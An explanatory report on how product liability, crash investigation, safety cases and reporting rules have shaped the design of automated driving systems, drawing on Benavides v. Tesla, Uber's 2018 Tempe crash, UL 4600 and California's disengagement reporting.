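# How product liability changed the engineering of automated driving systems, and what that suggests for software agents

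## How liability for a crash reaches the maker of driving software

Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or seller to pay for harm that a defective product causes. For most of the car's history, it has played a small part in claims over road crashes. Drivers' mistakes cause most crashes, so the injured person claims against the driver for negligence, or legal carelessness, and the driver's insurer pays. Driving automation moves some of those mistakes from the driver to the company that wrote the software. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, Smith (2017) expected the makers of automated cars to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs, with fewer crashes overall but a larger share of them traceable to an engineer's decision.

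In principle, the prospect of paying for a crash gives a maker a reason to build a safer system. But the cost falls first on the driver and the driver's insurer, and it reaches the maker only after much argument about who was supposed to be driving. Lawyers argue this in engineering terms, which are easiest to follow through the example of a single trip.

### One commute at five levels

SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its document J3016. The levels describe features rather than whole cars, so one car can operate at different levels at different times.

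A hypothetical commute illustrates the levels of driving automation. On the streets near her house, the commuter steers, brakes and accelerates herself, which is Level 0. Automatic emergency braking would not change the level, because it acts only for a moment. On the main road she turns on cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead (Level 1), and on the freeway she adds automatic steering (Level 2). She is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout. When traffic thickens, she turns on a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. The car now performs the whole driving task, and she can look away as long as she takes over when the car alerts her. At the office she gets out, and a Level 4 feature parks the empty car. A Level 5 feature could have driven the entire trip, and any other. Engineers call a feature at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system, or ADS.

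Each feature below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its maker designed it for. For the traffic-jam feature, these might be freeways, low speeds, fair weather and clear lane markings. When the jam clears, the car is about to leave that domain, so it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the commuter puts down her phone. A disengagement occurs when the automation stops driving, whether she ends it or the system does. Lower-level features can disengage more abruptly. In one of SAE's examples, a camera fails and a Level 1 steering feature displays a message at the same instant it disengages.

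If the commuter has fallen asleep and ignores the request, the car should still reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. At Level 3, bringing it there is her job, and if she does nothing the vehicle may simply halt in its lane. At Level 4 the system has to do it alone, but SAE's definition lets even a Level 4 car stop within its current path of travel. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published the objection that a car that always stops dead in its lane would then qualify as Level 4, leaving no separate Level 3.

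As a remedy, it proposed distinguishing the stop that a damaged system can still manage from the stop that a sound system would reach in the same car on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in a live lane may be the best that any system could do. If a deer knocks out the sensors and the car stops in a live lane because it cannot detect a clear path to the shoulder, the automation has failed, even though the damaged system could do no better. A court makes a similar comparison when it considers whether a better design (here, spare sensors) would have prevented the harm.

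SAE assigns these roles according to how a system is designed, so a driver who neglects to watch the road "still has the role of driver". Makers of Level 2 systems have relied on this point in court, but it does not settle the legal question, because SAE warns that words such as "driver" may have different meanings in law. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, treats a stated level and ODD as a promise to the public about what a feature can do. The public may not understand that promise, since *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the clarity that the levels provide and what the people using them understand.

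### Three kinds of defect

In a product liability case, the court examines the product rather than how somebody behaved, as it would in a negligence case. The American rule makes a commercial seller liable for harm that a defect causes, and it recognises three kinds of defect. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reproduces this rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by judges, professors and practitioners.

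A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a camera mounted crooked on one car at the factory, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful the maker was. A design defect is present in every unit, as when a maker lets drivers switch on a freeway feature on roads with stop signs. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions about a foreseeable risk. Software has almost no manufacturing defects, because every copy is the same, and most disputes are about design. Design disputes also bring back some of the negligence inquiry, since deciding whether a design was "reasonable" partly means judging the people who chose it.

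*Benavides v. Tesla* illustrates these categories. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down for it, and his car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The parked car struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who was badly hurt. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, explains that the manufacturing claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car departed from Tesla's intended design. The design claim went to a jury.

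### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost.

States combine the consumer-expectations and risk-benefit tests differently. The California Supreme Court adopted both in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), so a product could be defective either because it was less safe than ordinary consumers expected or because its benefits did not justify its danger. According to Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the matching instruction for California juries, passing one test is not a defence to failing the other. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and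 Twerski defend the requirement of an alternative design, which they wrote into the *Restatement*, as the majority American position, and argue that consumer expectations cannot work as a test on their own.

Driving software gives that view some support. Few people have experienced a handover at 65 miles an hour, so it is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects of one. California's courts have also limited the expectations test. Axelrad (2026) describes *Harcourt v. Tesla*, in which a two-year-old climbed into a parked Model X and drove it into his mother. An appeal court held in March 2026 that the test did not apply because the mother had not shown that the car fell below the minimal safety that its ordinary buyers commonly assume. For fully automated cars, Norton Rose Fulbright's *Autonomous vehicles* (2016) suggested a more definite standard under German law, that of an ideal, diligent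 human driver, with affordable technology making up for biological limits such as reaction time.

Florida accepts proof under either test, and the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had evidence for both. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, although he also accepted that driving safely was his job. As alternative designs, the plaintiffs cited General Motors' Super Cruise, which drivers could not use outside its ODD, and a proposal by one of their experts to lock drivers out of automatic steering for a week after three forced disengagements. Tesla replied that Autopilot met 2019 industry standards, under which the driver decides when to use a Level 2 feature. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida left that dispute to the jury in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The judge also noted that, under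 any such claim, a maker does not have to build the safest possible product or insure the world against misuse.

### Is a camera worth its cost?

The arithmetic behind "reasonable" comes from a 1947 negligence case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For a design change, P is the amount by which the change would lower the probability.

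SAE regards driver monitoring, such as a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, as useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, where people are most likely to misuse the automation. The figures in the following example are invented. The camera costs $150 per car over the car's life, including software and the annoyance to drivers. Without it, one car in 10,000 will have a serious crash because the driver stopped watching while the car steered. The average loss is $5 million, so the expected loss is $500 per car. If the camera prevents 40% of those crashes, it saves $200 per car, more than it costs, and leaving it out is unreasonable. If it prevents only 20%, it saves $100, and the maker can defend the omission. The break-even point is 30%. A trial over such a camera would largely be a dispute about what percentage of these crashes it prevents, and the maker holds most of the data.

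The maker of driving software may owe only part of the damages from a crash, because courts can divide the blame. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. The judge in *Benavides* held that one injury may have several legal causes, so McGee's admitted inattention did not clear Tesla. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to CBT News (*Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*). The $243 million award consisted of $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, and about $43 million for Tesla's third of the roughly $130 million in compensatory damages.

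At the same one-third share, the invented camera saves society $200 per car but saves the maker only $66 in damages, and it costs the maker $150. A maker that considered only its own costs and ordinary damages would leave the camera out. Punitive damages can reverse that decision, so they matter more to design than their rarity suggests. But the *Benavides* award is not final. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the trial judge had refused to overturn it, and Tesla then appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict and to reject any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

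### Recalls and federal standards

A damages award does not require a maker to change its design, so Tesla could pay and leave Autopilot as it was. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can require a correction by ordering a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA can act without an injured plaintiff, but a recall does not compensate anyone. For software, the correction can be an over-the-air update.

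NHTSA also writes the safety standards that new cars must meet. Meeting them does not by itself bar a lawsuit, because under the federal statute, compliance does not exempt a maker from liability at common law (the judge-made law under which injured people sue). The standards are minimums, and a jury may find that a reasonable maker would have done more.

Meeting a federal safety standard does not usually protect a carmaker from a lawsuit, but it does when the suit would defeat something the regulator chose on purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had a driver's airbag, because the regulator had wanted a mix of restraint systems phased in over time. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a claim over a lap-only seat belt. The standard had also given makers a choice of belts, but preserving that choice was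 not one of the regulator's significant aims. For most of the past decade, this defence offered little to makers of driving automation, since no federal standard set how well the automation had to drive.

### From the victim to the insurer, and sometimes to the maker

Most people injured in crashes never sue a carmaker. They claim on motor insurance, which the law requires so that victims get paid, and which pays without any finding that the car was defective. *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works in Germany. The keeper of a car is liable for the harm it causes even without fault and must carry insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. If a defect in the automation caused the crash, the insurer may then recover its payment from the maker, which is called subrogation.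 Britain has a similar rule for automated cars, under which the insurer pays first.

The design incentive depends on that last step, and Pütz and colleagues doubt that insurers will often take it. The insurer has to prove the defect, and a company that sells household motor policies keeps few software engineers and may lack the car's data. The German product liability statute also ruled out much of what an insurer might reclaim. It did not cover damage to the defective car itself or to property in commercial use. It capped the maker's liability for injuries from one repeated defect at €85 million, ended claims ten years after the product went on sale, and excused defects that nobody could have detected at the time. (The European Union has since replaced the directive behind that statute with a new Product Liability Directive.)

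They also offer a commercial explanation for insurers' reluctance to sue. If makers bore the cost of crashes, premiums would move from motor insurance to product liability insurance, so motor insurers would destroy their own business by suing makers. This is the weaker part of the argument, because an insurer that recovers its money gains on rivals that do not, and holding back for the good of the industry would take unusual solidarity. The difficulty of proof is enough to explain most of the reluctance. The study's conclusion is a forecast based on the structure of the law, since hardly any automated cars were on the road and it did not count claims against their makers.

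Pütz and colleagues argued that whether the maker or the motor insurance pool pays for a crash affects how the car is designed. They were answering some German scholars who thought the question unimportant because car owners pay in the end, through either the premium or the price of the car. If the maker pays, they argued, an unreliable model becomes more expensive than its competitors and sells worse, whereas the maker bears much less of a cost that stays in the insurance pool. They proposed presuming a defect whenever a car crashes in automated mode, unless the maker proves otherwise.

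In the United States, the weak link matters less when injuries are severe. Many states require as little as $25,000 of insurance coverage for one person's injuries, so a badly hurt victim has good reason to pursue a claim against the manufacturer directly. Smaller claims mostly stop at the insurer, and each one that does further reduces the maker's $66.

### Grading the evidence that liability changed a design

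Smith called product liability's actual effects on safety and innovation "unclear and contested". Driving automation will not give a clear answer, because lawsuits, regulators, bad publicity and cheaper sensors have all influenced the same designs in the same years. Even so, the evidence that liability changed a design can be stronger in some cases than in others.

The best evidence that a particular pressure led to a design change is a documented reason, such as a recall filing, an internal memo, sworn testimony or an insurer's written condition that links the two. Board minutes recording that a maker added a driver-monitoring camera because of a verdict would be about the strongest evidence available. A memo from before the dispute deserves more trust than a press release from after it. A filing that cites a regulator's investigation is evidence of the regulator's influence rather than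 the influence of lawsuits.

Timing alone is weaker evidence that legal pressure caused a design change. A camera added a year after a verdict may be a response to it, but car programmes run for years, and the engineers may have chosen the camera before the trial began. The evidence is stronger if rivals that faced no lawsuit did not change their designs.

A design change that merely fits the incentive is the weakest evidence that liability caused it. A maker might add the camera because it fears liability or because it has found a cheaper supplier.

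## Uber's fatal test crash in 2018 and the spread of safety cases

In March 2018 an automated test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed in a crash with such a car. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within eleven days, so no court examined the car's design as part of their claim. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, examined the design in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which covers the engineering choices and the reasons Uber gave for them.

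### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own developmental ADS, which combined a lidar (a laser range-finder), radars and cameras. The system was meant to reach Level 4 on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, but for testing an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over. On the night of the crash the car was doing about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car's logs give this sequence:

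| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
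| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors kept detecting Herzberg until the crash, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and began tracking her as a new object, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It also wasn't designed to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalkers, and its operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

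Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, without alerting the operator. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

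Removing the one-second pause, the most notorious part of the design, would probably have changed little on its own. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began and needed nearly 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s². A rough calculation suggests that braking at that full rate from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. But under the jerk limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, which was more time than remained before impact, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. It mattered more that the software kept discarding her track during the four seconds before the pause.

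The Volvo also had factory emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars shared frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing. The factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, barely earlier than Uber's software had recognised the emergency, yet it avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a reputation to protect, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, got a similar result on a track, where a standard XC90 either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

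The last safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It dropped the note-taker after a tablet simplified the job, and could then run more cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's cars had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

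### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag can cause a crash. Rear-end collisions made up 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents in Uber's fleet in the previous 18 months, though the NTSB did not trace those to needless braking. Engineers can make any detector miss fewer people by making it more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms.

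The trade depends heavily on the human. Let p be the probability that a detected hazard is real, M the cost of hitting it, F the cost of a needless hard stop, and q the chance that the operator fails to step in. The car should brake when

p × q × M > (1 − p) × F

Suppose M is 1,000 times F, a ratio chosen only for illustration. If the operator misses one hazard in 100, the car should brake once p passes about 9%. If the operator misses 34 in 100, matching the share of time Vasquez spent looking down, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. Uber had tuned its braking for an attentive operator but had done little to check whether its operators were paying attention.

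The value of q also changes as the software improves. The NTSB cited decades of research on automation complacency, in which people become less likely to notice a failure as failures become rarer. Better software therefore makes supervisors less reliable, and a design that relies on them has to correct for that.

### Who bore the consequences, and what Uber changed

The terms of Uber's settlement are secret. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor for Yavapai County, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. She had taken the case because the prosecutor for Tempe's county had a conflict of interest. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for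 a system over which they had little control. The term only partly fits Vasquez, since she could have watched the road. But the NTSB, which also listed her inattention first among the causes, attributed it partly to Uber's poor oversight and weak safety culture.

When Uber returned to public roads on December 20, 2018, its new software kept an object's track when the object's label changed, and it included jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible intentions. Uber removed the pause, quadrupled the jerk limit and allowed emergency braking even when it would only lessen an impact. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's brake commands should take priority, so the factory braking could stay on. Two people again rode in each car, and a camera-based monitor sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also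 created a safety department separate from its developers.

Uber became more cautious largely by limiting where and how fast its cars drove. Before the crash, it tested in five locations at up to 45 mph. Afterward, it initially tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after dropping the pause, but a car seldom needs to brake violently at low speed, so that result is little evidence of what would happen at 45 mph.

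The best-documented causes of the redesign are two safety reviews, one internal and one that Uber commissioned from outside. The NTSB attributed most of the organisational changes to the outside review, and its investigators were pointing out problems to Uber while the work went on. The NTSB linked none of the changes to the settlement. Uber had stopped testing the day after the crash, before anyone could sue, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing a week later. The settlement ended the family's claim before the redesign had got far.

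Liability may still have had some influence. The prosecutor did not clear Uber until three months after its cars returned, so the company redesigned them under the threat of a criminal charge. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in May 2019, and a second death would have hurt it with prosecutors, regulators and investors. The evidence from before the crash is clearer, because Uber removed the second operator even though it owned the cars, wrote the software and employed the operators, and so could hardly have expected anyone else to pay for a death. In this case the threat of liability did not prevent the dangerous design, and investigation and public reaction did more to correct it.

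### How a safety case works

In 2019 Uber's self-driving group published a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain had required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The method suits driving software because no short test can cover everything a car may encounter, so the maker has to explain why its tests, analyses and operating limits are sufficient together.

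A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. A careful case also lists its defeaters, the conditions under which a claim would fail even if all the evidence for it were accurate.

Suppose Uber had written a safety case for the Tempe route from what it knew before the crash. The main claim might be that the test car does not expose pedestrians to unreasonable risk at up to 45 mph. The argument would be that either the software or the operator will react to anyone in the road, and that the two will rarely fail together. Uber could offer as evidence its tests of pedestrian detection, three weeks of operator training, a ban on phones, and about 50,000 trips along the route without hitting a pedestrian.

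The trips were too few to show that the cars were safe. At 11.2 miles a loop, they come to at most 560,000 miles. If an event has not happened in n miles, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is one death per 187,000 miles. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so Uber's record was compatible with a death rate hundreds of times higher. To show by mileage alone that its cars were as safe as those drivers, Uber would have had to drive more than 250 million miles without a death.

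Uber had evidence against the rest of the argument. Its operators repeatedly encountered jaywalkers, whom the software did not account for. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its infrequent camera checks found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The weakest claim was that the software and the operator would rarely fail together. If each missed one hazard in 100 and their failures were unrelated, both would miss one in 10,000, but if the operator looked down 34% of the time, that would rise to about one in 300.

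Uber's later changes closely match the repairs this imaginary safety case needed. The driver-facing camera provided evidence that operators were watching, and the factory braking added a layer of protection that did not depend on them. Lower speeds and a shorter route narrowed the claim to one Uber had a better chance of supporting.

### UL 4600 and Aurora's published case

The main standard for safety cases in automated driving is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety-testing and standards organisation, published in April 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. UL 4600 gives long lists of hazards, faults and engineering practices that a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver has to address, and a developer may have to justify leaving any of them out. It sets no pass mark and doesn't require any particular sensor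 or road test. Someone who had no part in making the developer's argument then assesses the case.

UL 4600 also calls for the developer to keep testing its safety case after launch, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a measurement to a claim. A developer might claim that its cars lose track of a pedestrian less than once in a given number of encounters, and then count such losses across the fleet. If the losses exceed that rate, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to revise the design or the case. An indicator that tracked how often the system changed an object's label could have exposed Uber's tracking fault long before the Tempe crash.

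Compliance is voluntary, and a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, largely because the people who compiled it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. Independent assessment is meant to catch that assumption, but it works only if the assessor has the time, access and courage to reject a case.

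Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, bought Uber's driving group in early 2021 and published its own safety case framework that August. The framework's main claim, that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, rests on the same five supporting claims as Uber's template. These cover normal driving; equipment faults; learning from problems; misuse and unavoidable events; and the company's trustworthiness. The framework can be adapted to tests with an operator aboard, as there was in the Tempe crash. A published framework shows outsiders the claims but little of the evidence, so they can't check whether Aurora has proved them.

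In spring 2025 Aurora completed its safety case for driverless trips between Dallas and Houston and began hauling freight there. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks, though Aurora maintained that the observer wasn't needed for safety.

### From voluntary practice toward law

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing an automated driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that the agency evaluate each one. Only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. NHTSA kept the submissions voluntary, and the push to make safety cases compulsory came later, largely through the United Nations.

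On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a maker to have a safety management system (an organised process for finding and controlling risks), build a safety case, and monitor its cars after sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that auditors must examine the management system, that each car must record safety data, and that the automation must drive at least as well as a competent human. Session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, describe the drafts as relying more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Meeting the competent-human standard therefore depends less on reaching a set score than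 on the maker defending its claim that the system drives that well.

The forum adopted the rules in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 (2026) sets provisions for approving vehicles, so in countries that apply it, an authority judges the maker's submission before the car goes on sale. The other form, a global technical regulation, is the one that concerns the United States, but it does not bind American makers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text into national law, and that a signatory that decides it cannot must give written reasons. According to UN News, the new framework was expected to enter into force about a month after adoption.

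American rules are at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in mid-July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Meanwhile, NHTSA was looking for older vehicle standards to drop, according to the law firm Covington's review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

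Representative Latta introduced the most direct American proposal, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, in February 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. It would forbid a company to sell an ADS, or a car equipped with one, without a safety case, which the bill defines as claims, supported by arguments and evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. NHTSA would have to make this requirement a federal safety standard by September 30, 2027. The safety case would have to describe the system's hardware, software and ODD, its hazard analysis, and how the car detects pedestrians and recognises the limits of its domain. The maker would have to hand it over only on request, and would not need approval before selling the car. The bill's deadline for a separate rule on crash data, September 30, 2026, has passed, so a version enacted now would need a new timetable.

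The bill would let a maker temporarily disable equipment that supports human driving while the automation is in control, if the maker does so for safety reasons and has a safety case that meets the bill's requirements. In Tempe, Uber broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's automatic braking, because none required it. The NTSB had asked specifically for oversight of test fleets, but the bill might not cover a fleet like Uber's. Its main duty concerns vehicles entering commerce, and it also widens an existing exemption for test vehicles that the maker agrees not to sell.

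In exchange for the federal duty, the bill would stop states from banning the sale of a system whose maker has developed a safety case. It preserves lawsuits by stating that compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". That clause would defeat the simplest defence, that a maker with a safety case is not liable. Existing federal law has nearly the same wording, but the airbag claim in *Geier* still failed because it would have obstructed a deliberate federal choice. A maker could try the *Geier* defence under the bill, but it would be weak, since a rule that leaves the design to the maker involves few such choices. It would be stronger if NHTSA's planned requirements specified how a car must behave in particular situations.

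### The safety case in court

A safety case can help a maker defend itself under the risk-utility test, because a record of the alternatives engineers considered and why they rejected them is close to what the jury needs. It also helps against punitive damages, which generally require something worse than an honest mistake, such as conscious disregard of a danger. It helps less under the consumer-expectations test, where the maker's reasoning is largely irrelevant.

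A safety case can also prove that the maker knew about a hazard. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank, after evidence that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger and that cheap remedies existed. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced amount. If Uber had written a safety case before Herzberg's death that listed inattentive operators as an unresolved hazard, her family's lawyers could have used it as similar evidence.

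But a company that writes no safety case gives up the defence and keeps most of that risk. Uber had no formal safety plan at the time, yet its records of the 18 operators and its training on jaywalkers were still damaging evidence of what it knew. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving truck group, had emailed executives to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents and to urge that two people ride in each one. Uber would probably have had to produce all of this in a lawsuit.

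A maker faces the greatest legal risk when it records a hazard and does nothing about it, and less risk when it acts. Federal courts and most state courts do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, although they may admit the repair if the maker denies that a better design was feasible. Uber would have had difficulty denying that, because it solved the radar conflict within nine months. California's state courts do not apply this protection to strict liability claims.

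A cautious maker might instead keep its hazard analysis vague, or route it through lawyers and claim that it is confidential legal advice. Either approach is hard to reconcile with a safety case, which an independent assessor has to read and which NHTSA could demand under the SELF DRIVE Act. Congress addressed a similar problem in accident investigation by barring the use of NTSB reports in civil damages suits. The SELF DRIVE Act as introduced contains no such bar for safety cases, so a plaintiff could seek the maker's safety case in discovery and show it to the jury.

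## California's disengagement counts and the federal crash reporting order

A safety case depends on evidence from the road, and the company that built the car holds most of it. Two American authorities have required developers to report some of this evidence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the testing of automated cars in the state, collected counts of disengagements, while NHTSA collects crash reports. A company has much more control over when its test drivers take the wheel than over whether its cars crash.

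### What California counted

The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the draft of the state's new rules, shows the old definition of a disengagement as deleted text. Under that definition, a company had to report each time the automation switched off because of a detected failure in its technology, and each time safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". Companies filed these counts once a year, along with the miles they had driven in autonomous mode, and journalists used the two figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

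The rule's weakness was that the company decided afterwards which takeovers safety had "required". Suppose two fleets run identical software on the same streets for 100,000 miles each. In each fleet, the software gets into 400 awkward situations, 20 of which would end in a collision if nobody took over. Fleet A tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt and reports every takeover. Fleet B tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, then replays each takeover in simulation and reports only those in which the simulated car hits something.

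| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Situations heading for a collision | 20 | 20 |
| Takeovers by the driver | 400 | 60 |
| Disengagements reported | 400 | 20 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 250 | 5,000 |

Fleet B's disengagement rate looks 20 times better with the same software, but Fleet B is more dangerous to other road users. If one in 20 of its late takeovers fails, it should expect one collision from those 20 situations. It could improve its rate further by moving its testing from city streets to quiet freeways.

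Real companies made similar choices, and some explained them. In its first report, published in January 2016, Google wrote that its drivers took over far more often than safety required, and that it used a simulator to decide which takeovers to count. Apple had logged tens of thousands of takeovers and software disengagements in about 25,000 miles before it began counting only "important" ones in mid-2018. It then logged 28 in about 56,000 miles. Francesca Favarò and colleagues, who studied the reports from 2014 to 2017, called the data fragmented and said the regulation had several shortcomings.

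None of this proves that anyone delayed a takeover to improve a statistic. But in 2020, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt criticized disengagement counts in an essay called "The Disengagement Myth", and Waymo said the counts gave no useful insight into its system's abilities. Both companies ranked near the top on the measure at the time, which makes their criticism more credible.

### What California put in its place

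In April 2025 the DMV proposed to fix the disengagement count by including more events. Companies would have had to report monthly, include takeovers that the driver simply judged appropriate, and stop omitting events because a simulation predicted no crash. Developers objected that routine takeovers would obscure the serious ones, and the DMV conceded. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

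The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, according to *USA*, a notice from the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They require a company that tests with a driver aboard to report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automation from driving reliably. The company must file monthly, giving the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause, and it still cannot use simulations to justify leaving out a takeover. The California DMV allowed 120 days before this duty began, so it started in late August.

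A driver who takes over out of courtesy to a cyclist no longer adds to the count. But the company still decides whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction, and some of the worst driving errors happen while the system is working as designed. Uber's software in Tempe detected no fault in itself while it repeatedly discarded its track of Elaine Herzberg. The DMV's definition extends to situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and a company that reads that phrase narrowly will again look better, because it will count fewer takeovers than one that reads it broadly.

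The state has also moved toward counting outcomes. The California DMV's announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists wider collision reporting and a requirement to report vehicle miles travelled. For test fleets, the collision requirement mostly means sending California a full copy of the report the company must already file with NHTSA.

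### Who reports a crash, and when

That federal report comes from an order NHTSA first issued in June 2021. The current text, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since June 16, 2025. It binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it, so car owners and drivers have no duty to report. In spring 2026 there were 106 such companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order. They include carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and fleet operators.

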